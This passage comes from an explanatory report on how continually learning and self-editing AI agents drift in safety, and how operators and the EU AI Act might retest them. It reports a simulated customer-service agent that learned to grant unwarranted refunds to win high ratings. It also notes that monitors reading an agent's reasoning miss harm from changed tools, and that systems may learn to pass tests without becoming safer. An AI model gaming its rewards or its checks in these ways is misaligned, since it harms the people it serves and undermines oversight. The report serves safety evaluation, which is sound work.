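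That contrast exaggerates the difference, because the researchers had searched for tests that the unchanged agent passed and the changed one failed. Across all candidate tests in the search, the changed agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 (32%) and the unchanged ones failed 833 (24%). This eight-point difference is a better guide, but the candidates also came from a search for failures, so they don't show how often agents fail in ordinary use. One failure came from a tool an agent had written for itself, in which hiding private details was optional and no longer the default.

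Retesting only general ability could miss such changes. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) fine-tuned a model with seven billion weights on medicine, then law, then programming. The safety score in the table combines refusals, truthfulness and lack of bias.

| | Safety | The three subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 91.4 | 38.2 | 46.1 |
| After ordinary fine-tuning | 43.6 | 62.7 | 44.8 |
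| After fine-tuning with SafeAnchor | 85.2 | 61.4 | 45.7 |

Ordinary fine-tuning halved the safety score but barely changed general knowledge. SafeAnchor, which keeps updates away from the directions in the weights that matter most for safety, prevented most of the loss. The models tested are old and small, and people chose the training material, so the effect may be larger or smaller in a current model that edits itself.

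### Whether goals change as well

A system that refuses less has not necessarily acquired a different goal. The closest evidence of a changed goal comes from a simulated customer-service agent. Shao and colleagues followed it for 100 rounds and tested it on ten queries after every ten rounds. Its behavior was safe until round 60 and then got much worse. According to the logs, it had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. Afterwards it treated refunds as a way to get high ratings, at its employer's expense.

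This is a learned shortcut, and deleting a few notes might remove it. Some researchers worry about a deeper change, in which an agent thinks about what it wants, revises its goals and keeps the revision. In an informal 2026 survey of AI safety researchers, eight of the nine who answered expected continually learning agents built on language models to reflect on their goals. Only three of seven expected such reflection to cause significant goal drift in the first transformative agents, defined as those able to do most of the world's full-time jobs.

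One respondent thought reflection would mostly happen when an agent's tendencies conflicted or when its goals gave no clear guidance in a new situation. An agent with a single consistent goal would then have less reason to change it. The survey's organisers called it fairly low-effort, and respondents could skip questions. Even if the seven were a random sample of the field, three out of seven would be consistent with a true share from about 10% to 82%. The survey shows that some specialists take goal drift seriously, but it provides very little evidence about how likely goal drift is.

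### Testing where a system could go

The customer-service agent would have passed any test given in its first 50 rounds. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes testing how a system changes as it learns, as well as its condition at release. The proposal covers systems that learn through their context or saved notes and those that change their weights.

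Their proposal describes a system at each moment by its capabilities (what it can do) and its propensities (what it tends to do, such as telling the truth or refusing requests). Evaluators would expose many copies of the system to long series of simulated tasks and users, some ordinary and some hostile. At regular intervals, they would pause learning and test each copy. The results would show how often ordinary use leads to unsafe behaviour and how much effort an attacker would need to cause it.

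The results would also provide training data for a monitor that predicts how a system's capabilities and propensities will change, given its current state and upcoming tasks. An operator could then stop the learning before the system became unsafe.

Pacchiardi and colleagues do not say how much compute or labor this would take, but the timetabling model allows a rough estimate. Suppose evaluators run 100 copies and test each one 20 times with 1,000 questions. Generating the two million answers takes 4 × 10^19 FLOP, or one fifteen-thousandth of the model's original training compute. Human review could easily be the larger burden. If people check one answer in a hundred and spend a minute on each, they need more than 330 hours.

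Testing every version takes far more compute when each user's copy learns separately. If a company had a million users and tested each copy on 1,000 questions a day, the tests would use 2 × 10^22 FLOP a day. After a month, they would have used as much compute as the original training. This is why Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it infeasible to test every step and want to predict some of the results.

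However, prediction may fail if tiny differences in experience grow rapidly, as they do in weather systems, because two almost identical copies could soon behave very differently. A system might also have several stable patterns of behaviour, and the simulations might never reach the dangerous one. One example would show that either problem exists, but no number of safe runs can rule it out. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest starting with today's systems to find out how serious these problems are, and preferring learning methods whose effects are easier to predict.

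### A procedure for retesting

An operator can't wait for these questions to be settled. A practical approach is to set rules in advance for how much testing each kind of change requires.

| What changes | When to retest | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Weights or learning rule | Before the new version goes into use | The short check |
| Tools or scaffold | Before first use | The short check, and the tool itself on private or hostile inputs |
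| Saved notes | After a set number of additions, and after any unusual reward or complaint | The short check with the notes in context |
| Access to new data or systems | Before granting the access | Full tests of the harm that the access makes possible |

The short check should include requests the system ought to refuse, harmless requests that resemble them, and tests of both the skill the change was meant to improve and several unrelated skills. The harmless requests help detect the excessive refusals that Zhao and colleagues found. A large drop in safety, or an unexpectedly large gain in any skill, should trigger the full set of safety tests, including tests for dangerous abilities.

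Guo and colleagues show that part of the re-evaluation can be quick. After each round of fine-tuning, their system tests the model on 200 harmful requests, which takes about five minutes. If refusals have fallen by more than 5% from their original level, it runs a short repair. But 200 requests can miss rare failures. A model that passes all of them could still fail about 1.5% of the time, and ruling out a failure rate of one in 10,000 takes around 30,000 requests.

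The district should always compare a new version with the last one that passed the full tests. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) warns that gradual drift may not be detectable at any single step. Suppose each update lowers a refusal rate of 99% by one point, and an alarm sounds when the rate falls by more than 5% of its earlier value. If the district compares each version only with the one before, 20 updates can reduce the rate to 79% without an alarm. If it compares each version with the last fully tested one, the alarm sounds at the fifth update.

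*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes comparing saved notes with a fixed reference record. A program converts both texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measures the distance between the lists. This could show which notes to examine first, but the distance may hardly change when a note loses the word "not".

Operators should run the tests on a copy with learning switched off and discard the copy afterwards. Otherwise the system may learn from the tests and get better at passing them without becoming safer. Operators should check what the system does as well as its written reasoning. Das and colleagues built a monitor that read an agent's reasoning and caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs, with false alarms on 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the harmful outputs that came from changed instructions or memory, but only 55% of those from changed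 tools, because the reasoning can look harmless even when a changed tool causes harm.

To be able to restore an earlier version, the operator has to save the weights, notes, tools, scaffold and settings together, somewhere the system can't alter them. Restoring only the old weights would not have fixed the coding agent, because its notes caused the problem. The operator also needs a log of every change and what prompted it, to work out later which one did harm. Fan and colleagues point out that an edit written as code can be read, compared and reversed. But restoring the system doesn't undo what it has already done, such as sending a confidential email.

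Fan and colleagues also recommend that whenever a model modifies itself, the new version be evaluated for safety as well as task performance, and that a person confirm it before use. This would have been easy in their experiment, where eight sessions produced three edits to review. The reviewer should see the test results as well as the code. Anyone could read that their best edit added 0.5 to one setting throughout the network, but they couldn't tell from the code what else the edit changed. The reviewer should also be free to reject an edit that raises the score, which is difficult for someone whose job depends on that score.

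With a million personal copies, nobody could approve each change. People would have to approve the learning method and the limits on its effects, and the operator would automatically pause any copy that crossed a limit. Some useful learning would be lost. Strict limits could also delay changes that make a system safer, and several of the surveyed researchers thought continual learning might make small faults easier to fix. These possible delays are a reason to make the short check fast and to let an operator return to an approved version without waiting for permission.

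### Why compute is a poor trigger

The European Union's compute thresholds would not trigger any of this testing. If Fan and colleagues' model was trained on ten trillion tokens, the one-third threshold for companies that modify someone else's model is 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP. A self-editing session used at most 9 × 10^18, so

5.4 × 10^23 / (9 × 10^18) = 60,000 sessions

A company running one session a day would take 164 years to reach the threshold, even if every session counted towards it. The separate threshold of 10^25 FLOP would take even longer to reach.

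Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem. If Guo and colleagues' training examples averaged 500 tokens, each round of fine-tuning used about 3 × 10^17 FLOP, a thirtieth of the maximum for a self-editing session. Three such rounds halved the model's safety score. A threshold low enough to cover them would also cover a huge number of harmless changes.

The gap is smaller for models that the AI Act already classes as posing systemic risk. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate these models and to assess and reduce those risks, regardless of how much compute a particular change used. The gap matters more for smaller models and for companies that modify models made by others.

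The Act deals with continued learning more directly in its rules for high-risk systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends on its purpose. A program that draws up timetables probably isn't, but one that assigns pupils to schools normally would be. Under Article 43, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. If a system continues to learn, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. Article 15 also requires developers to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later learning.

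The Oxford essay says that current rules, including the AI Act, assume a clear line between development and deployment. These provisions are a partial exception, and they resemble approving a learning method and its limits in advance. They suit a system that adjusts a few known settings within tested bounds. If a model writes its own edits, its changes would be much harder to document in advance, because neither the provider nor the assessor knows what it will try.
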